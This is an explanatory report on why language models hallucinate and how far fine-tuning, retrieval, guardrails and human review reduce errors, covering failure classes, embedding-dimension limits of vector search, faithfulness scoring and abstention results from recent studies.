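# Limits of retrieval, guardrails, fine-tuning and human oversight as remedies for unreliable language models

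## Kinds of failure and where each remedy acts

Large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, make errors in some of their replies, and their false statements are as fluent as their true ones. Organisations that use these models rely mostly on four remedies: they train the model further (fine-tuning), give it documents to work from (retrieval), run automatic checks on its output (guardrails) and have a person look at the result (human review). Each remedy removes some kinds of error, leaves others in place and can introduce new ones. Which errors a remedy can fix depends largely on what caused them.

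### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights so that its predictions fit the examples better (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In a second stage, post-training, they train the resulting "base model" to answer questions and follow instructions.

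Predicting text well is a different aim from stating truths. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example that a good predictor should suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after the word "tuna". Both suggestions are useful on a phone keyboard. But if somebody asks what a particular person had for lunch, at most one of them is true, and next-token prediction includes no step that checks which.

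A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Errors in the training text are an obvious suspect, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take all plausible statements of some kind and split them into a valid set V and an error set E. Build a test that is half true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors drawn at random from E. Label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number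 of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_IIV is the share of test statements the classifier mislabels (IIV stands for "Is It Valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small for a question like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at that threshold, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pre-training keeps it small. So where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, err_IIV is large and the model must output falsehoods. Birthdays lack such a pattern, unlike spelling, and the model is especially likely to get a fact wrong if it occurs only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, a base model's expected hallucination rate on birthdays is at least 20%.

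The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, though that would be a very bad model of language. Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain where it lacks the facts, and Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for the failure to do this thoroughly. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will get models that guess. This argument about incentives is less conclusive than the theorem, but it does explain why models still produce falsehoods after years of work to prevent them.

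A more sweeping claim is that every model must hallucinate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises the proof, which uses a technique from the theory of computation. It involves listing all possible models and constructing a "truth" that differs from each model's output somewhere. The proof shows that no model can be right about everything, but it does not give the error rate a hospital would need to choose a system.

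### Six failure classes

Researchers commonly sort hallucinations by what they contradict. Cossio distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text. A summary can be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in the source document. Sorting errors by cause is more useful for choosing a remedy. In the rest of this report, a failure class is a group of errors with the same cause, so that one remedy tends to work on all of them or none.

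Four of the six classes below are adapted from Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, who drew them up to explain why detectors that catch one sort of error miss another. They treat an answer as the product of two steps. The prompt activates an association from training, which they call a key, and the key yields an answer:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over keys of P(key | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, key)

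Failures can arise in either factor. The experiments are consistent with this account but don't establish it as the mechanism inside the model. Even so, it distinguishes the classes of failure more precisely than everyday description would.

In failures of *missing knowledge*, the model did not learn the fact firmly in training, so even with the right prompt it spreads probability over right and wrong answers. A question about Kalai's birthday is an example.

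*Wrong knowledge.* The right key leads with high probability to a wrong answer. The usual case is an out-of-date fact. Examples come from Full Fact's study *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in which the British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists individual answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek's chatbot still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had taken over.

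A model *misuses the supplied text* when the prompt contains what the answer needs but the answer departs from it. Tong and colleagues describe a narrower case, "context distraction", in which the wording of the prompt makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. In their example, the question is whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second condition rules Clapton out, but the model answers Clapton, possibly because the record label is linked much more strongly with his name in the training text. This kind of failure also includes mishandled documents and figures. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Google's Gemini gave 12,210. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's checkers reconstructed the calculation as the total up to 1 August, 14,526, minus July's 2,316.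 The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals of 1 August.

*Unstable inference.* Several keys or lines of reasoning have similar probabilities, so random sampling decides between them and the same question gets different answers. Several chatbots in the Full Fact study said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, and on others that it was in 2022. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

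An answer fails by *omission* when everything in it is true but it leaves out something the reader needed. A summary of a meningitis guideline might give the antibiotic and its dose but leave out the steroid that should be given with it. Full Fact found a milder form when several models gave a single answer about rules that differ among the four nations of the United Kingdom, without the caveat that it applied in only part of the country.

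*Disallowed output* breaks the law or one of the organisation's rules, whether or not it is true. For example, a customer-service assistant may not be allowed to paste the internal discount list into an email to a customer, even if every price is correct.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the causes of error overlap. They assign each error to one class only after it has occurred, by testing separately whether the model can produce the fact and by generating the answer repeatedly. An outsider who sees one wrong answer usually cannot run these tests. The outdated answer about the prime minister, for example, could come from old training text or from an old web page that a search returned, and these two failures need different remedies.

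The mix of classes also varies widely with the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Tong and colleagues attribute 47.6% of errors to wrong knowledge, 37.4% to missing knowledge and 11.2% to context distraction. On DROP, where the questions concern a supplied passage, context distraction accounts for 57.0% and wrong knowledge for 8.6%. They warn that the percentages are only roughly comparable because the labelling rules differ between benchmarks. Still, a remedy that supplies missing facts could address a much larger share of the errors on TriviaQA than on DROP, and an organisation that has never classified its own errors cannot tell which benchmark its task resembles.

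### The four remedies in order of action

Before a model is used, fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers. This changes the model's weights, so it affects every answer the model gives afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe the main forms: training on examples from a particular field, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and rewarding answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics or code. Developers do most fine-tuning before release, and an organisation can add a round of its own.

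In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The model's weights do not change. A chatbot that searches the web before answering does the same with a very large collection of uneven quality.

A guardrail is a separate check that passes, blocks or changes a model's input or output. The guardrails discussed here mostly check output, after the model has produced an answer. A guardrail can be as simple as a list of forbidden phrases or as elaborate as a second language model that compares each sentence with the source documents.

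Human review comes last. A person reads the output and accepts, corrects or rejects it before anyone acts on it. This oversight is effective only if the reviewer can notice errors and has the time to look for them and the power to intervene. An organisation can formally satisfy a requirement for a reviewer without meeting any of these conditions.

The order matters because the early remedies prevent errors and the late ones have to find them. Retrieval is the natural remedy for missing knowledge, and for outdated knowledge if the collection is current. It does not directly address disallowed output, for which guardrails are the usual tool. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, to follow rules or to keep to the supplied text, but people must choose the training examples before they know what users will ask. A reviewer could in principle catch any class of error, but omissions are hard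 for both reviewers and guardrails to detect because the answer contains no false sentence to find. The errors that reach the last stage are not a random sample, because they got through every earlier stage, and several safeguards may miss the same cases (correlated failure).

### Counting what is left

A remedy's value depends on the residual error, meaning the errors that remain once it is in place, including any it has added. For each class c, let e_c be the percentage of answers that fail in that way and r_c the share of those failures that the remedy removes. If a is the percentage of answers in which the remedy creates a new error, then

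residual error = Σ over classes of e_c × (1 − r_c) + a

Suppose that 10 in every 100 of a system's answers are wrong, 4 of them because of missing knowledge. The organisation then adds retrieval, which removes three quarters of the missing-knowledge errors and none of the others. In one answer out of 200, it also brings in an irrelevant passage that makes a correct answer wrong.

| | Before retrieval | Removed | After retrieval |
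|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The five other classes | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Errors that retrieval adds | – | – | 0.5 |
| All errors, % of answers | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this as a 75% cut in missing-knowledge errors, but the user sees only 25% fewer errors overall. Even flawless retrieval, with no misses and no new errors, would leave an error rate of 6%.

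The formula works only if each wrong answer is counted once, under its main cause. It also leaves out correct answers that a guardrail blocks. These need a separate count, because the user isn't misled but still doesn't get an answer they should have had.

Remedies also have uneven effects in tests of real systems. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two further questions. Web search cut the hallucination rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by half, from about 60% to about 30%, but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking by less than a third, from 53.8% to 38.2%. On the research questions, search reduced Opus's rate of references to nonexistent sources by about 82%, from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of claims that the cited source does not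 support by about 65%, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Most of the remaining errors were unsupported claims, which are harder to spot than fake references. Newer models have since replaced both of these, and error rates on deliberately difficult questions don't show how often models err on everyday ones. Full Fact found the chatbots accurate on many of its questions.

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how the system is used. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the consistent performance of an intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed. An editor who wants ideas for headlines may welcome a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7.5%, but could manage without it. A pharmacy that answers 1,000 dosage questions a day would go from 100 wrong answers to 75. If it can tolerate only one wrong answer in 1,000, it needs remedies that together remove 99% of the original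 errors, across every class of error that occurs. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, it would also need to test about 3,000 representative answers and find no errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing techniques do not meet that stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues list retrieval, fine-tuning for factual accuracy and training on difficult inputs among the techniques that lower failure rates, but conclude that "none can yet ensure the high reliability required in critical domains". They conclude the same about combinations of methods. They also report that hallucinations had generally become less likely since January 2025, though mistakes on complex tasks remained common. More capable models have appeared since the report was published in February 2026. These may well start from lower error rates, but an organisation would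 still have to show that the remaining rate for each class of error is low enough for its own use.

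## How retrieval misses the right document

Retrieval can remedy missing and outdated knowledge only if the right passage reaches the model. No search method will help if the collection lacks a fact or has it wrong, but a search can also fail to return the right document when the collection contains it.

### Five steps and their errors

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) give a full description of an ordinary pipeline built on 40,181 passages from medical abstracts. Suppose a travel insurer copies it for an assistant that answers customers' questions from the company's policy documents.

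Software first splits documents into chunks, since a whole document covers too many subjects to compare with one question. Bal and Puhan use chunks of up to 512 tokens, with neighbouring chunks sharing 50, so that a sentence on a boundary has a good chance of staying whole. An overlap that small won't keep a rule and its exception together if they are half a page apart. Suppose an insurer's policy covers cancellation because of illness, but two paragraphs later it says, "This does not apply to conditions diagnosed before purchase." If the split falls between them, the second chunk doesn't mention cancellation. When a customer with asthma asks whether she can cancel, the search finds only the rule, and the assistant tells her that she is covered.

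A second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. In this pipeline every vector has 1,536 numbers, whether the chunk has ten words or 400, so some detail is lost. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of retrieval pitfalls, links this compression to a failure it calls "lexical collapse". For example, the insurer's plans TG-204 and TG-240 might get nearly identical vectors although they cover different things.

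In nearest-neighbour search, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and software returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest, here the first ten. Closeness does not depend on date, so if the 2024 and 2026 editions of a policy differ in a single figure, the old one can easily rank first. A date filter solves this if someone recorded the dates. Larger collections also contain more irrelevant chunks that happen to lie near a question. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) identifies "blind spots" in off-the-shelf retrievers, which are particular entities that they tend to miss, and reports that simple classifiers can predict them.

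Many systems add a reranker, usually a slower model called a cross-encoder, that processes the question and one chunk together and scores the pair. Bal and Puhan rerank the top 30 chunks and keep the best ten, so a chunk initially ranked 31st is lost however relevant it is. Reranking can also discard useful chunks, such as the insurer's exception, which looks irrelevant to a question about cancelling. On 250 test questions, reranking raised the relevance score for the retrieved chunks from 0.809 to 0.852 but lowered the score for covering the needed evidence from 0.887 to 0.852. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so neither change is certain.

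Finally, software builds the prompt by pasting the chunks into the model's input with an instruction, in this case to answer only from the excerpts and otherwise to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources". If the software leaves out headings, the model may receive "The excess is €500" with no sign of which plan or year the figure applies to. Relevant chunks may still lack sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer.

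Despite these errors, retrieval is clearly better than no retrieval. In Bal and Puhan's test, answers scored between 0.658 and 0.701 for relevance to the question with retrieval and 0.287 without it. The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction, because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, both wrote and graded the answers. An instruction to decline without evidence would also lower the score of a system with no documents.

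### A limit on single-vector search

Better document splitting and date filters can fix several of these errors. They do not remove a limit that Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, which applies to any system that represents each document or chunk as a single vector.

Take n documents, each with a vector of d numbers (d is the embedding dimension), and scale all vectors to length one. The score of a document for a query is the dot product of their vectors: multiply them number by number and add up the results. A query vector retrieves a set of k documents with margin γ if each document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Some margin is necessary in practice, because rounding and small changes of wording shift the scores. If every possible set of k documents has such a query vector, then

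C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n. Equivalently, d must be at least log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T, with vectors v_i and v_j. Under u_S, document i scores at least 2γ more than j, and under u_T it is the other way round. Adding the two inequalities gives

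(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

The difference between two vectors of length one has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d = (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. Each set has its own ball, so this is also the maximum number of sets.

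For γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the minimum dimensions are:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Web-scale search mostly uses vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096, so the theorem's minimum for small sets is very low by comparison. The larger minimums need correcting. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every set of k documents must be retrievable, the largest possible margin in any dimension is about 1/(2√k). For k = 100 that is 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 is impossible at any vector length. With a margin of γ = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of 335 for a million documents instead of 425.

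Bangachev and colleagues also prove that a dimension proportional to k × log(n/k) is enough to come close to the best margin. This quantity grows slowly with the size of the collection. With k = 100, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by only 75%.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point to an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents from a collection of any size, so five are enough for any pair. This assumes that any margin between the scores of the right documents and the rest is acceptable, however small. In practice, stored vectors have limited precision. For one such construction with a million documents, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

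### From the theorem to real searches

To test how many dimensions training needs in practice, rather than the minimum possible, Weller and colleagues ran a "free-embedding" experiment, which uses no text. An optimiser adjusted the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents ranked highest for its own query, and they added documents until this failed. The breaking point was 10 documents with 4 dimensions and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to the results extrapolates to about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. Weller and colleagues treat these figures as a best case because a real embedding model also has to derive its vectors from language.

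The ceiling of 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions is an extrapolation. The curve behind it fits the measured points almost perfectly, but 1,024 dimensions is more than 20 times the largest size tested. The ceiling also depends on the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which measures how high a relevant document scores relative to the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, and needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. The ceiling may still matter for current products, because developers of text embeddings almost never use the sigmoid loss, which has performed worse for them.

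Weller and colleagues then built a plain-language test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair within it. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. The test measures recall, the percentage of correct profiles that appear among the first results.

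| Search method | 46 profiles, first 2 results | 50,000 profiles, first 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed (single vector) | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embed (single vector) | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever (single vector) | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors) | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 97.8% | 93.6% |

These scores are surprisingly low for such simple questions, but they do not confirm the theorem. The free-embedding experiment fitted all pairs of 46 documents into 12 dimensions, while Promptriever has 4,096 and still fails. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests other weaknesses. Unfamiliar material is not the main weakness either, since training a model on similar questions raised its recall in the first 100 results to 11.2% at most.

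Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, offer a better explanation: embedding models turn questions into the wrong vectors, even though the document vectors are mostly usable. They kept the document vectors fixed, gave an optimiser the correct documents, and used it to find a good query vector for each question. These query vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets. Then they had embedding models produce the query vectors from the text of the question, as a real system must. Recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%, even after further training. On LIMIT, the model Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training questions perfectly but achieved 6.8% on new questions about the same 46 profiles.

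The 95% is an upper bound that may be higher than a real retriever could reach, because an optimiser that knows the answer can choose a vector that nobody could infer from the question. Wikum and colleagues also warn that part of the gap may come from their training set-up. They prove that learning good query vectors can be infeasible for methods that use only aggregate statistics of the training data. This proof is weaker evidence here than the experiments, because they built the task for the proof and it can be solved quickly with ordinary linear equations from individual examples.

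The theorem proves that when the dimension is too low, some sets of documents can't be retrieved with the required margin, but it doesn't prove that any of the insurer's customers will ask for one of those sets. The QUEST benchmark has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per question, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets. Its 3,357 questions use almost none of them, and the insurer's customers would also ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Weller and colleagues reply that users increasingly combine conditions, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and that such requests join documents with little in common. This is plausible for legal research or for an analyst's database. But they cannot predict which combinations will fail, and their theorem doesn't cover searches that tolerate some mistakes. Most RAG systems do tolerate them, because ten chunks can include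 eight useless ones and still answer a question that needs two. The low recall that Weller, Wikum and their colleagues measured is therefore a stronger reason for concern than the theorem.

### Other ways to search

The right alternative depends on where the passage gets lost. To find out, an organisation can collect real questions, mark the passages that answer them, and check which of those passages remain after each step. VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* reports a rule of thumb from the LIMIT team that a system has hit the geometric limit if it keeps finding only one of several required documents. The work of Wikum and colleagues suggests this diagnosis is too quick, because a badly placed query vector produces the same symptom.

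BM25, a keyword search formula from the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In effect it uses a very long vector with a place for every word in the vocabulary, which is why it does so well on LIMIT. It also distinguishes TG-204 from TG-240, but it handles synonyms poorly. When Weller and colleagues replaced terms in the small LIMIT collection, for example "glasses" with "spectacles", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embed's by 38.9%. The LIMIT team therefore recommends hybrid search, which merges keyword and vector results. Hybrid search doesn't always improve results. Bal and Puhan's hybrid scored 0.820 overall, close to the 0.822 they got with vector search alone and the 0.827 with reranking. Hybrid search still seems the obvious first thing for the insurer to try, given its plan codes.

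**Several vectors per document.** Multi-vector models keep one vector for each token. For each token of the question, software finds the best match in the document, and the document's score is the sum of these matches. Details that a single vector would blur can then count separately. In the test by Wikum and colleagues, GTE-ModernColBERT, after training on LIMIT questions, found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new questions, while the single-vector model found 6.8%. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) addresses the objection that one longer vector might do the same job. For ranking documents, Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct cases in which single vectors would need exponential size but multi-vector representations of moderate size suffice. On ANDOR, a benchmark they built from these cases, further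 training helped multi-vector models substantially and single-vector models only marginally.

Token vectors take more storage and computing time, since a full chunk of 512 tokens needs hundreds of vectors instead of one. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (Zhang, Kam and colleagues, 2026) makes them easier to adopt by extracting usable token vectors from existing single-vector models without retraining. *LEMUR* (2026) reduces the computation needed for searching by using a single learned vector per document to select candidates, then running the full comparison only on those. But this brings back a first stage in which the right document can drop out.

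**Rerankers.** Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from 2025, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one input, and it matched every question correctly. A strong reranker can evidently do the task, but only if it receives the right documents. With 50,000 profiles, Promptriever's first 100 results contain 18.9% of the correct ones, and even a perfect reranker given those results could not recover the rest. Giving the reranker more candidates helps, but each one adds computation.

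**Repeated search by agents.** In the pipeline above, the system searches once and then answers. In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe the alternative, in which a language model chooses what to search for, examines the results and searches again until it decides to stop. This helps where no ranking method can, such as when a customer asks about a plan that the insurer has renamed. The current terms don't mention the old name, so the system must first find the notice of the change and then search for the new name. Mishra and colleagues warn that errors can compound, because a wrong passage in the first round affects the queries in the second. The agent also has to recognise when information is missing. After finding the rule on cancellation, it may stop without looking for an exception.

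Adding more queries can make retrieval worse. When Bal and Puhan had a model rephrase each question three times and merged the results, the relevance score of the retrieved chunks fell from 0.809 to 0.671. But the model wrote all the rephrasings in advance, so the result is weak evidence about agents that adapt each query to what they have already found.

**Long inputs.** The Gemini test also shows that a system can avoid search entirely by giving the model the whole collection. The 46 profiles come to roughly 5,000 tokens, but the full LIMIT collection would be about 5 million, which the system would have to process for every question unless it could reuse the work. Mishra and colleagues also cite research on earlier models that often overlooked relevant text in the middle of long inputs, and a perfect result on 5,000 tokens doesn't show that newer models have overcome this at much greater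 lengths. Sending everything is still attractive for an insurer with 60 pages of policy documents, because it keeps every rule in the same input as its exception, but someone would have to remove the 2024 edition first.

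## How models misuse the documents they retrieve

A model can get the answer wrong even when the search returns the right passage. It may misread the passage or mix in something from its training. If the passage lacks the answer, the model may supply one anyway. It may also accurately repeat a passage that is wrong.

### Relevant, sufficient, faithful and true

Suppose a customer of the travel insurer asks what excess applies to medical claims under plan TG-204. The excess is the part of a claim that customers pay themselves. The insurer lowered it from €500 to €250 in January 2026, so the correct answer is €250.

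A document is relevant if it concerns the subject of the question. A general page on how excesses work is relevant, but it doesn't give the figure for TG-204. Sufficiency is a stricter condition. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient context for a question if and only if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right kind of thing, such as a sum of money here. The text must also settle the question. If the model receives the 2024 and 2026 terms without their dates, they contradict each other and the context is insufficient. Some inference is allowed. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but the text is sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

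A′ does not have to be true, so the 2024 terms alone are sufficient context even though they lead to the wrong answer, €500. Joren and colleagues chose this definition partly so that software can judge sufficiency while a system is running, when nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

A faithful answer agrees with the supplied text, and a true answer agrees with the world. The four notions can come apart:

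| Text the model receives | Sufficient? | Answer | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 terms (€250) | Yes | €250 | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 terms (€250) | Yes | €500 | No | No |
| 2024 terms (€500) | Yes | €500 | Yes | No |
| General page on excesses | No | €250 | No | Yes |

When the model retrieves the 2024 terms, it follows its instructions but still gives the customer the wrong figure. Deleting the old terms would help, but a better model wouldn't. When the model retrieves the general page and answers €250, it must have guessed the figure or learned it in training. The figure is correct this time, but an employee cannot confirm it against the page, and the same behaviour will produce an error when the terms next change.

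### A high score without any documents

Software that measures faithfulness does not always use this definition. In the biomedical test by Bal and Puhan, average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 under all five retrieval strategies, with overlapping confidence intervals, although some strategies returned many more irrelevant passages than others. This suggests that a mediocre search need not make the model depart from its sources. Bal and Puhan credit this result to their instruction that the model use only the excerpts and admit when these are insufficient. They may be right, but every strategy ran with the same instruction, so the test can't isolate its effect.

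When they gave the model no documents at all, faithfulness rose to 0.978. The reason is that their scoring software, DeepEval, accepts a claim unless it contradicts the supplied text. In effect, it calculates

faithfulness = claims that do not contradict the text / all claims

The software checked only whether the text contradicted each claim, so almost every claim passes when the text is empty. If it had required the text to support each claim, any factual claim would have failed against an empty text.

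This leniency also affects the scores with documents. If a model were given the general page on excesses, answers of €250 and €900 would both count as faithful because the page names no figure. A score of 0.90 therefore means that GPT-4o-mini judged about a tenth of the claims in an average answer to contradict the text. It doesn't show how many of the other claims the text supported. Bal and Puhan warn against using faithfulness alone and recommend reading it alongside relevance to the question, which was very low without documents. Buyers of an automatic grounding check should ask whether it looks for support or only for contradictions.

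### Wrong answers with and without enough information

Joren and colleagues investigated whether RAG systems fail because the retrieved text lacks the answer or because the model misuses the text. To sort large numbers of cases, they built an automatic rater by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions, one worked example, the question and the retrieved text. The rater agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. A much cruder method, searching the text for the known correct answer, agreed with the labels in 81% of cases.

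They also tested how several models from 2024 answered these 115 questions, using the human labels to separate the 63 with sufficient context from the 52 without it:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
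| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The counts are too small to rank the models, since Claude's 3.2% is only two answers. But every model gave some wrong answers even with sufficient context, and better search could not have prevented those errors. When the context was insufficient, the models declined to answer only half to two thirds of the time.

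Retrieved text also seems to make models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Part of that drop occurs because the documents make more questions answerable, but Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text also makes models more confident.

On three larger question sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, far more than in the table, where the questions depended heavily on the text. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of these answers from training. The models could also guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, with an even chance of being right, or combine facts in the text with what they already knew. For example, a text might list the actresses in a film, and the model might know which of them had a role in the sitcom *Married...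 with Children*. The rater also made some mistakes.

A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore tried guided abstention, which combines the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the two signals into a risk of error, and the system declines when the risk passes a chosen threshold. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. For Gemini on one question set, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of questions. If that gain is in percentage points, it would mean roughly 35 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions asked. In some settings there was no gain, such as for Gemma on a set where it got most answers wrong.

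Retrieval still helped on balance. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the small model Mistral 7B answered 32% of questions correctly without documents and 46.6% with them. Its wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%.

### The same weakness in newer models

All of these models are now old. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest test on newer ones, PFaithBench, which is built from 3,344 pairs of nearly identical texts. Both texts in a pair come with the same question, but only one contains the key fact. Models must answer only from the text and otherwise reply "I don't know". Because the question stays the same, a difference in behaviour must come from the text or from chance, rather than from the difficulty of the question.

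They tested 39 configurations of openly available models, counting a model twice if it can run with or without a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. By their count, 35 of the 39 lean towards answering when they should decline. Some results:

| Model | Answers without the key fact | Declines with the key fact | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
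| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 55.7% |

A model "gets both right" when it answers correctly with the key fact and declines to answer without it. The 64.4% for Qwen3.5-9B is the highest of all 39 results. Turning reasoning on made unsupported answers more frequent in 10 of the 12 Qwen models tested with and without it, though Qwen3.5-9B improved considerably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable answers may be the cause, since it often counts "I don't know" as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues made much the same argument about benchmarks.

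An answer without the key fact counts against the model even if it is true, whereas Joren and colleagues would have scored it as correct. These figures are therefore not error rates in the usual sense. The test also doesn't cover the strongest commercial models, but it shows that the habit Joren and colleagues found in 2024 persists in many models that an organisation could download and run today.

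### When documents contradict what the model has learned

Some unfaithful answers come from a knowledge conflict. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, distinguish conflicts between the supplied text and what the model learned in training, conflicts between two supplied documents, and conflicts within the learned knowledge. They trace the failure to follow the text to pre-training, which rewards a correct prediction equally whether the information came from the text or from memory. Pre-training does not specifically teach a model to prefer the text when the two disagree.

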